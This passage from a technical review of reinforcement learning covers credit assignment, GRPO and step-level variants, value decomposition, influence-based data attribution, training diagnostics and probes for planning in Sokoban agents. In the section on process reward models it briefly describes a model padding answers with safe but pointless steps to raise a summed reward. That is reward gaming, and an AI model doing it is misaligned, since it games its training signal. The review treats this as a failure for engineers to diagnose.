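Later methods divide the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that fits a reward to each state and action so that the rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to its return. Another method spreads the return evenly over the episode, which would give each move of a lucky short trip 4 and each move of a safe trip 1.5. An even spread can still support learning over many episodes, but it is nearly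 useless for explaining a single one.

### Hindsight and alternatives

Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from an outcome. Zhang describes it as reweighting past actions in the light of what happened. The weight is a ratio:

P(action | state, outcome) / π(action | state)

The numerator is the probability that the agent took the action, given the outcome, and the denominator is the probability that its policy would choose that action. A ratio of 1 would mean that the choice had no bearing on the outcome. Suppose a robot picks each of two routes half the time. If it falls, it must have taken the short route, so the ratio for that route is 1 / 0.5 = 2. If it arrives, the probability that it took the short route is 0.44, and the ratio is 0.89. The short route therefore gets all the blame for falls and slightly less than its share of the credit for arrivals.

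Counterfactual credit compares the action with an alternative from the same state:

Δ = E[return | action] − E[return | alternative]

A route's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. The short route's credit is 4 − 6 = −2 against the safe route and 4 − 5 = −1 against a route picked at random. Measuring from one lucky trip would give 8 − 6 = +2 against the safe route, which has the wrong sign. To interpret a credit score, an engineer needs to know which alternative was used and how many trips the score is based on.

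Shapley values extend the idea to several contributors at once. Rodemann and colleagues used them to divide an optimiser's score among its settings. SHARP, a 2026 method, uses them to divide credit among cooperating language-model agents. Zhang reports that it beat single-agent baselines by an average of 23.7% and multi-agent ones by 14.1%.

Logs alone may not be enough to calculate counterfactual credit. Zhang proves this with an example that can be adapted to a robot. Suppose a robot takes a ramp on half of all days and a lift on the others, arrives every time, and chooses based on something that isn't in the logs. Perhaps the ramp always works and the lift would have failed on the ramp days. Or perhaps the lift always works and the ramp would have failed on the lift days. The ramp is better in the first case and worse in the second, but the logs are identical, so no analysis of them can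 determine which route is better.

Engineers can fix this by restoring the exact state before the choice, running both actions from there, and repeating the comparison. This is usually simple in a simulator but may be impossible for a language-model agent that has been browsing live websites. Zhang also notes that feeding a model the same text again does not necessarily restore its exact internal state, so engineers should first measure how much the results vary between supposedly identical runs.

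### Opening up a learned value

The charts that separate a task reward from an exploration bonus belong to a larger group of methods, which divide an agent's value estimates into parts. An agent that reports 4 for one route and 6 for the other gives an engineer a ranking and nothing else. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, compare three ways of dividing such numbers. Juozapaitis and colleagues divide a value by the source of the reward, Yau and colleagues describe it through the future states the agent expects to reach, and Towers and colleagues divide it by time. For the two-route example, the divisions would be:

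| Division | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| By source | Moves −2, arriving +8, falling −2 | Moves −4, arriving +10 |
| By expected outcome | Goal 0.8, fall 0.2 | Goal 1 |
| By time step | −1, then 5 | −1, −1, −1, then 9 |
| Value | 4 | 6 |

Division by source is probably the most useful here. The short route saves 2 in moves but loses 2 in expected falls and another 2 in missed arrivals. An engineer who thinks the robot is too cautious can use these figures to see which reward to change. The expected outcomes are better for finding errors in what the agent has learned, since an engineer can compare a predicted fall rate of 0.2 with the real one. Towers and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown that division by future states works in complex environments.

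Their own method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, changes the network so that it predicts a separate reward for each of the next N steps, plus one total for everything later:

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ] + E[γrₜ₊₁] + … + E[γᴺ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁] + E[everything later]

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the parts always add up to the ordinary value. But many different sets of rewards have the same total, so an engineer cannot extract the parts from a finished agent and has to retrain it.

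Towers and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. These totals are similar, but the discounted rewards at each time step are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down. The undiscounted totals are equal, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. An engineer who wants the drone to choose the treasure would therefore change the discount factor.

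To retrain existing agents cheaply, the researchers had new networks imitate the old ones while learning the separate rewards. In one set of runs with 25 predicted steps, the new agents scored slightly more than the originals in all three Atari games:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 387 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

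Training ran about 10% slower. For Space Invaders, the predictions showed a reward about every eight or nine steps, which fits a game in which the player can fire only periodically. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted reward came slightly sooner for firing than for doing nothing, and the predictions after that were the same. An engineer can conclude that the agent expected to fire soon anyway, so the choice hardly mattered.

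*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests using the retrained agent either to replace the original or to explain it. If it replaces the original, the explanation is faithful, because the agent adds up these same predictions to choose its actions. If the original stays in use, the predictions come from a different network that has learned to behave like the original, and the two may disagree in unfamiliar situations. The method also explains little when rewards are rare, because it still combines all expected rewards beyond the last predicted step into a single number.

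### A test with 100 users

Towers designed the charts of predicted rewards for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. For everyone else, a language model summarises the chart in a sentence. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the summary alongside its chart on 100 people from a crowdsourcing website.

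The researchers trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and had to pick which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
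|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% |
| Summary and chart of predicted rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% |

The predicted rewards were much help to participants for only one of the four goals. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, participants did little better than chance. They also gave this explanation the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. When they felt confident or very confident in an answer based on it, they were right about 37% of the time.

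These results are a good reason not to give such explanations to the general public. But they are weak evidence about engineers, who would know that dots bring frequent rewards and energy pills rare ones and could look for that pattern in the chart.

The summaries can also be wrong. Towers gives an example from Breakout in which the chart would have informed an engineer better than the summary. Each predicted reward was the probability of breaking a brick, and the highest prediction was 0.27. The language model still wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick in three steps, "with a high level of confidence".

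### Past credit and present expectations

An explanation of what a trained agent expects is easy to mistake for an explanation of how it learned. A robot that learned by one-step updates and one that learned from full returns can both end up expecting −1, −1, −1 and 9 on the safe route. Charts of their expectations would then be identical, even though one of them undervalued the route on its first six safe trips.

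A chart from the middle of training contains more information. If the robot in the value table had learned its rewards separately, with the same one-step update, its expectations for the safe route would be:

| Stage | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After six safe trips | −0.98 | −0.89 | −0.66 | 3.09 | 0.56 |
| After full training | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 6 |

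The chart after six trips shows that the robot has almost fully learned the penalty for the first move but only about a third of the reward for the last one. However, a fully trained robot that reaches the goal only 41% of the time would also expect about 3.09 on the last move. The engineer needs the training record to tell whether the low value comes from slow credit assignment or a real risk of failure.

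| Record or method | Credit during training | Present expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Log of temporal-difference errors and traces | Yes | No |
| Value estimates at one moment | No | Yes, as single numbers |
| RUDDER, hindsight or counterfactual scores | Only if training used them | No |
| Division by source, outcome or time | No | Yes, in parts |

The third row causes the most trouble. An engineer can calculate counterfactual scores for any agent, and the scores may correctly identify the decisive action. But if the learning algorithm assigned credit some other way, the scores do not explain why the agent learned what it did.

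### One score for a whole answer

The difference matters most for language models, because the usual way of training them to reason hardly assigns credit within an answer at all. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, the advantage of attempt i is

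Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. If one of four attempts is correct, each of its tokens gets +1.73 and each token in the other three gets −0.58. A correct attempt may contain a mistake that the model later fixed, and GRPO reinforces the mistake as much as the correction. If all four attempts are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

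The method would also reward luck if applied to the two-route robot. Suppose a group has two safe trips that return 6 each and two short trips, one that returns 8 and one that ends in a fall and returns −12. Subtracting the average of 2 gives the lucky short trip +6 and each safe trip +4, before dividing by the standard deviation. Over many groups, the −14 for the fall outweighs the credit for lucky trips, but an engineer who examined only the lucky trip would see the robot learning to take the worse route.

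GRPO is popular partly because it doesn't need a second network to estimate values, and such a network is hard to train on texts thousands of tokens long. However, the credit GRPO assigns becomes less informative as attempts get longer. According to Zhang, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens for a problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. In one set-up for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. One wrong command on turn 3 can spoil such an attempt, and GRPO then penalises dozens of sensible actions as much as the wrong one.

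Zhang describes a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained with GRPO settle into repeating themselves, for example by calling the same tool with the same inputs. The researchers who identified it attribute it to credit that is too noisy to distinguish useful actions from redundant ones. An engineer who knows this can look for repeated actions in high-scoring attempts, because GRPO reinforces every action in those attempts.

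### Credit for single steps

Many researchers have tried to replace the single score. Zhang's survey, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes 56 methods whose main contribution is a way of assigning credit. These four differ in how they find the important steps:

| Method | How it assigns credit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Samples new continuations from points within an answer and counts how many succeed | Better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems |
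| SPRO | Removes a step and measures the fall in the probability of a correct answer | Training 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO |
| GiGPO | Compares actions that different attempts took from the same state | Better than GRPO on simulated household and shopping tasks |
| CARL | Updates only the actions where the policy's entropy is high | Same performance with 72% fewer gradient updates |

VinePPO's counts are the easiest to read as an explanation. If eight of ten continuations that start just before a step succeed, but only two of ten that start just after it do, the step probably contains a mistake. The drawback is the compute needed to generate the continuations. CARL needs less compute, but Zhang cautions that high entropy doesn't prove that an action affected the result.

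Some methods adapt GRPO rather than replace it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes GRPO-λ, which brings eligibility traces to language models without a value network. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GRPO's score for the whole attempt and adds credit only within one segment it selects as pivotal. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes others that branch an answer into a tree, score it in segments, or calculate a reward for each token from the difference between two models' probabilities.

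Scoring each step can introduce new faults. Zhang describes a dispute over how to combine the scores from a process reward model, a network that rates each step of an answer. Most methods add the scores. PURE's developers use the lowest score instead, arguing that a model can raise its total by padding an answer with safe steps. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Adding three more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 1.9 to 4.6 but leave the minimum at 0.1. If a model starts writing long, correct but pointless preambles, an engineer can check which rule its training uses.

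The reported gains do not show which method is best. Zhang declines to rank the methods because the studies used different models, data, tasks and computing budgets. In a sample of 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents reported results from repeated training runs, so some of the gains may depend on a lucky random seed.

Researchers also disagree about whether finer credit justifies the extra computation. The computation VinePPO uses for continuations could instead be used to run more attempts with GRPO, and averaging over more attempts also reduces noise. Zhang found no systematic comparison and conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as attempts get longer. For short mathematics problems, an engineer may do better with GRPO's coarser credit.

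LaRe makes the explanation part of the training. A language model writes down why each step helped or harmed, and LaRe converts the text into a reward. Zhang notes that developers can read these texts when they debug an agent. The texts are closer to the algorithm than an explanation written afterwards, but only the reward affects the agent, so the engineer should check that the reward matches the text.

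GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so an engineer who coloured the tokens by credit would see a single colour. That uniform colouring can still be the faithful explanation. For example, a model might start opening every answer with the same useless phrase. Removing the phrase and rerunning the model might show that it has no effect on the result. The model may still have learned it because it happened to appear in answers that scored above their group's average, where GRPO gave it the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

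## How can engineers trace a behaviour back to the training run?

A language model that opens every answer with a useless phrase may have learned the habit by chance, from a badly designed reward, or because of a bug in the training program. Wenninghoff notes in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* that an agent's performance depends on the algorithm, training design, data and reward. Developers find it hard to measure what each contributes, so they often resort to trial and error.

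The two-route robot could learn to take the short route for at least four reasons:

| Cause | Example | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The robot never tried the safe route | The log has no safe trips |
| Reward | Each move costs 3 instead of 1, so the short route is worth 0 and the safe route −2 | Safe trips return −2 |
| Settings | The discount factor is 0.8, so the routes are worth 3 and about 2.2 | The configuration file contains 0.8 |
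| Bug | The program records every fall as an arrival, so the short route seems to be worth 8 | The log has no falls, but a video shows some |

All four robots behave alike, so the engineer has to examine the training to tell them apart.

*What Broke & Why* lists six common causes of a failed run: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. If the training reward rises while performance on the real task falls, the reward is probably at fault. If the reward never changes and the program reports no error, two pieces of software may be failing to pass data to each other. According to the book, the reward is the cause that engineers suspect too rarely.

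### Removing one record

Once an engineer suspects the data, the next step is to find which records mattered. Researchers measure a record's influence by how much some result would change without it, but different studies have measured different results.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, studied estimates of how well a policy would perform. Hospitals can't safely try out a new treatment policy just to see what happens, so researchers estimate its value from records of what doctors did. A transition is one step in such a record: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is

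influence = estimate without the transition − estimate with all the data

Suppose an engineer has logs of five trips on the short route, four that arrived and one that ended in a fall. The estimated value is 4. Without the fall it would be 8, so the fall has an influence of +4, or 100% of the estimate. Each arrival has an influence of −1, or 25%. In a log of 100 trips with 20 falls, removing one fall would change the estimate by 4%.

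The most influential record in the small log is accurate, and deleting it would make the estimate much worse. Gottesman and colleagues therefore show influential transitions to an expert instead of removing them automatically. In their experiments, they flagged any transition that changed the estimate by more than 5%. If no transitions are flagged, the estimate appears reliable. If a flagged transition leads to a state where nobody in the data took the action the policy would take next, the data can't support an evaluation of the policy.

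The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation data covered 346 patients and 6,863 transitions, and the method flagged six transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, began with a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure, yet the patient received no treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal one, the transition was no longer influential. In another case, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp.

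This is a good way to find bad data, since it narrowed thousands of transitions to six for the doctor to check. However, the result depends on the estimation method as well as the data. Three methods applied to the same simulated cancer patients each gave a different set of most influential patients. The scores also measure influence on an estimate of the policy's value, so they don't explain why the policy chooses a particular action.

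### Retraining without a group of attempts

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, attribute actions to past experience. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. Retraining the agent once for every missing attempt would take far too long, so they remove attempts in groups:

1. A neural network converts each attempt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar attempts.
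2. A clustering program sorts the attempts into groups.
3. For each group, the researchers retrain the agent without it, keeping the starting parameters and all the settings the same.
4. In the state they want to explain, they compare each retrained agent's action with the original agent's, and keep the groups whose removal changed the action most.
5. If several groups remain, they choose the one whose removal changes the data as a whole the least.

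In a small grid with a goal and pools of lava, the researchers sorted 60 attempts into ten groups. Three of these groups accounted for every decision the researchers tested. Some of the attempts behind a decision never came near the square where the agent made it, so an engineer who examined only nearby experience would have missed them.

The results for the submarine game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Removing one of the eight groups cut the agent's estimated value from 86 to 3, so the agent clearly needed that experience, yet only 3% of decisions were attributed to that group. Whichever group the researchers removed, the retrained agent chose a different action from the original agent in about 90% or more of states. To judge whether a group's content caused the change, an engineer would also have to retrain without a random group of the same size. The groups with the most decisions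 attributed to them were also, almost in order, the ones whose removal changed the data least, which suggests that the fifth step strongly affected the results.

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people to choose the attempt that best explained an action in the grid. 70% of the time, people chose one that the method had identified. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They could only partly confirm three of the original study's main claims, and could not support the claim about people's choices.

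*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes actions to segments of attempts rather than whole attempts, which helps when one long attempt contains both good and bad behaviour. *TREX* (2026) applies attribution to agents with several objectives.

### When the agent gathers its own data

Ordinary data attribution assumes a fixed dataset. It estimates what the agent would have learned from the same data with one record missing. This assumption fails for an agent that learns by acting, because each record changes the policy and the policy determines which records come next.

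Suppose the robot that always chooses the route with the higher estimate falls on its first trip, switches to the safe route and takes it for the next 999 trips. The log contains safe trips only because of that fall. Without it, the robot would have tried the short route again, and in about 57% of training runs it would never have switched. An engineer who deletes the fall and retrains the robot on the rest of the log will miss this influence, because the robot will still choose the safe route.

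Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by considering only one round of training at a time. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy with it. During the update the batch is fixed, so they can ask how each record in it affected that update:

1. They choose a target, such as the probability of a certain action or an approximation of the expected return.
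2. They calculate how the parameters would have to change to increase the target.
3. They calculate how each record changes the parameters.
4. They multiply the two together. The score is positive if the record moves the parameters in the direction that helps the target, and negative if it moves them the other way.

The table applies this to a robot that picks each route half the time. The target is the log probability of the safe route, and a single parameter controls the choice. The robot's expected return before it moves is 5, so each trip's advantage is its return minus 5.

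| Trip | Estimated advantage | True advantage of the choice | Influence on choosing the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, arrives | +1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Short, arrives | +3 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Short, falls | −17 | −1 | +4.25 |

The lucky short trips are the harmful records, because they make the worse choice look better than average. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in FrozenLake, the slippery grid. They estimated the true advantages by running the agent many times from the same state and action. In many of the most harmful records, the training program's advantage estimates had the wrong sign and were far from the true values. An engineer who finds such records should check how the program assigns credit before blaming the environment.

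The scores can also show how a behaviour develops. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues tracked an agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, they were mostly records of the agent following another car. By the end of training, most scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern.

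### Training without the harmful records

If some records make the policy worse, removing them should improve it. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing the harmful records from single rounds and repeating the update from the same starting point, which consistently gave better policies. When they filtered every round, the agents needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training across the test tasks. Removing records at random made training worse, so the gain did not come from using less data. However, they tried several amounts of filtering and reported the best, so an engineer who has to pick an amount in advance may gain less.

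They also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the data in each round and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

Filtering could be dangerous in tasks with rare accidents. If the probability of a fall were 0.05, the short route would be the better choice, and the falls would be the harmful records because they push the robot away from that route. Removing them would improve the robot's choice of route, but the robot would then underestimate the risk.

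Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, since they do not measure what would have happened to the whole run without a record. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question by defining influence as the change in the final result from removing one use of a record and replaying all later training, including the collection of new data. Replaying a run for every record would be impractical, so the paper estimates the change from two effects. The optimisation effect comes through later parameter updates, and the sampling effect comes through the new data the changed policy would collect.

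In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that steadied the lander seemed harmful within one round of training but improved the policy in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of records, retraining for two rounds and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real changes put the sets in the same order.

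| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Single-round scores | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The new estimates are better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to attribute a behaviour to one record. The sampling effect made almost no difference here, perhaps because it had only two rounds to build up. It would matter far more for the robot whose first fall led to 999 safe trips. Liu and colleagues also say the effect may be larger in other settings.

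Even weak scores can be useful for filtering, because errors on individual records partly cancel out. With the optimisation effect alone, Liu and colleagues matched ordinary training across six tasks with about 43% fewer attempts on average. But their method trains on each batch twice, and it took longer than ordinary training in two of the tasks, Ant and FrozenLake.

### Looking at a whole run

Engineers need a precise question to use influence scores, but they often start with only a vague sense that something is wrong. Tools that display a training run can help them find that question.

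Wang, Gou and colleagues built *DQNViz*, a tool for analysing deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from images. They used it on an agent learning Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The tool draws each game as a line of actions and rewards, and lets the engineer search for patterns such as a long run of moves to the left.

The agent explored by acting at random 5% of the time. The display showed that some random actions interrupted a deliberate move towards the ball and cost the agent a life. Others were useful, because they freed the agent when it was hesitating or repeating the same movements without scoring. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the program to act at random only when it detected one of these unproductive patterns. They compared the methods over 25,000 steps, averaging ten runs:

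| Random actions | Number used | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 1,269 | 4,199 |
| 2% of the time | 492 | 3,781 |
| Only during unproductive patterns | 503 | 4,899 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the diagnosis. The agents acted at random about equally often, but choosing the right moments to do so increased the reward by 30%. Comparing the new method only with the 5% rate would not have ruled out the possibility that the gain came from acting at random less often.

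Saldanha et al., in *ReLVis*, point out that DQNViz works only for one environment with a few discrete actions. Their tool also compares runs, so an engineer can see how a design choice affected the strategies that agents learned. *Vizarel* (2020) draws an agent's stored experiences as points on a map, with similar ones close together. If a robot had never taken the safe route, a region of the map would be missing.

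Newer dashboards monitor the training of language models, where the computing infrastructure can itself cause failures. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes one for agents that write software. In one run, 94.1% of 34,816 attempts finished. The other 2,000 or so included attempts that timed out or failed because the test environment did not start. The software classed these as noise and left them out of the training. Counting them as wrong answers would have penalised the agent's actions for faults in the machines. When the reward drops, the LEGO-RL team first checks why attempts ended.

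*UNIPO* (2026) describes a display that draws a whole training run as a set of rings, one for each measure, such as the reward or the size of the policy's changes. An engineer can read along a spoke to see what else changed when the reward fell. But two measures that change at the same step may both be effects of something the display doesn't show.

### Seeds, settings and bugs

Sometimes the only cause is the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Henderson and colleagues with showing in 2018 that implementation differences, reporting choices and the use of only a few seeds can change an experiment's conclusion. Two programs said to use the same algorithm may therefore perform differently because of code details that nobody considered part of the algorithm.

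This can easily happen with the robot that never explores, which learns the better route in about 43% of training runs. Suppose two teams each train it three times with identical programs. About one time in five, one team will succeed in at least two more runs than the other, and it could easily credit its own improvements for the difference.

*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, compares agents trained to defend a simulated network. One used PPO's default settings, and the others changed only the learning rate, the discount factor or the limit on policy changes. Each change gave a drastically different result after 2.5 million steps. With two of the changes, the agents were still improving at that point, so a longer experiment might have ranked the settings differently.

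The behaviour may also come from an ordinary programming error. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists 11 types of fault, based on 27 examples found by manually examining faulty programs and developers' questions. The researchers checked the list with 19 developers and researchers, but with so few examples it is unlikely to be complete. They also built DRLinter, a tool that looks for these faults in a program's code without running it. It found faults in 15 programs they had broken on purpose and in six real ones. Such a check takes far less time than a training run, so it makes sense to do it first.

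Many faults also produce no error message. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a safety layer that replaces an agent's dangerous actions with safe ones before they reach the robot. If the training program records the original action together with the result of the safe one, the agent will learn that the dangerous action works. The training curve may look healthy until someone removes the safety layer.

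### Testing a suspected cause

Engineers can use logs to find a possible cause, but not to confirm it. An engineer might notice that runs with a low learning rate produced safer robots. If the team lowered the learning rate in the same week that it corrected the simulator, either change could be responsible. To find out, the engineer has to change one factor, keep everything else the same and train again.

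A single rerun is rarely enough to show that a repair worked. The robot that never explores takes the safe route in 43% of runs without any repair, so one success after a supposed repair could be luck. Five successes in five runs would happen by luck only about 1.5% of the time. Using the same seed for the original and repaired runs does not remove the problem, because as soon as the two robots behave differently, the same random numbers apply to different situations.

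Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose a robot takes the short route after training with a discount factor of 0.8 in a simulator where it falls only 5% of the time. The engineer suspects both numbers, because the discount factor should be 1 and the real robot falls 20% of the time.

| Discount factor | Probability of a fall in the simulator | Short route | Safe route | Robot's choice |
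|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 2.2 | Short |
| 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 6 | Short |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | Short |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | Safe |

Correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tested them separately would wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but each additional possible cause doubles the number of reruns. When full reruns take too much compute, the engineer can restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the behaviour appeared, as Hu and colleagues did for single rounds. This can't reveal a cause that took effect before the checkpoint.

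*AI Training Manager* (2026) describes an AI system that watches a run and adjusts its settings during training. The researchers tested it on agents that had to reach a goal without collisions, deliberately setting the policy's learning rate ten times too high in some runs and ten times too low in others. In both cases, the manager brought the rate back to between 0.0002 and 0.001, around the healthy value of 0.0003, and the agents recovered. When the rate started too high, the manager also raised the penalty for collisions and reduced the reward for varied actions. Because it changed several settings together, the experiment doesn't show which change rescued the runs.

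*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider et al., 2025) applies formal causal analysis to finished policies. The researchers randomly disturb an agent's actions during a task, measure the effect on its total reward, and use the results to learn a simple causal model of why the agent succeeds or fails. In tests that included a robot playing table tennis, this method revealed biases and failure modes in the policies. Because the researchers made the disturbances themselves, the results are much better evidence of cause than a correlation in a log. They show which actions cause the failures, but an engineer would still have to retrain the robot to find out why it learned those actions.

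## How can one tell whether a trained network plans?

An engineer who has traced a policy to its training run may still not know what the network computes when it acts. Two networks might both send the two-route robot along the safe route in every training building. One reacts to yellow tape that happens to mark the start of every risky route, while the other works out what would happen along each route and compares the results. If someone locks a door halfway along the safe route, the second network can send the robot along the risky route, but the first will send it to the locked door.

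Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy without giving it a planner or a model of the problem. A network may still develop something like planning if that brings more reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when choosing what to do. Researchers look for signs of this in the agent's behaviour, in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an action), and in the effects of changing those activations.

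### Giving the network more time

One test for planning is to give the network more time, which usually helps a planner but has no obvious benefit for a fixed set of reactions. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

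The best all-round network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, keeping a memory from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion training steps. When trained agents had to wait for up to 10 steps at the start of harder levels, the share they solved rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with waiting.

This suggests that the network plans, but extra time can also help an agent that doesn't. For example, the network passes much of its information between neighbouring squares, so extra time might just let information spread across the whole board. Researchers have to look inside the network to rule out explanations like this.

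### Reading future moves from the activations

A linear probe is a small program used to predict something from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for one possible answer. Researchers fit the weights to examples and leave the network unchanged. Suppose the two-route robot's network has two activations at the start, 0.6 and 0.2, and the probe's weights for "safe route" are 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1, and a positive score predicts the safe route.

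Bush and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a Sokoban agent of the kind Guez and colleagues had built. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its moves.

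The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the arrows first followed a short, blocked route and then switched to a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent waited. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could predict its future moves well.

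Being able to predict a network's future moves from its activations is not enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, but the task needs no planning. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Because the robot always avoids the yellow tape, a probe can predict its whole journey from an activation that records the tape.

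### Changing the plan

A causal intervention changes the activations while the network is running, to see whether the action changes too. In the small example above, subtracting 0.8 from the first activation and adding 0.4 to the second turns the score from 1 to −1. If the robot then takes the short route, the network was probably using those activations. But a network that only reacts to tape could also pass this test if the intervention changed the activation that records the tape. A better test is to change a later step and see whether an earlier action changes, or to change part of a plan and see whether the rest adapts.

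Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels that resemble the two-route example. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in the other, it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of untrained, random probes.

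| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the activations affect the agent's route. In the plotted examples, the arrows also changed along parts of the long route where nobody had intervened, as they should if the agent had formed a new plan. The random probes are an important comparison because even arbitrary disturbances to the network sent the agent down the long route about 30% of the time.

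These levels were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult standard levels and tested several probes. The table gives each probe's F1 score and how often an intervention had the intended effect on the agent's action. The F1 score penalises both missed and false predictions and has a maximum of 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked |
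|---|---|---|
| Directions of the boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Directions of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
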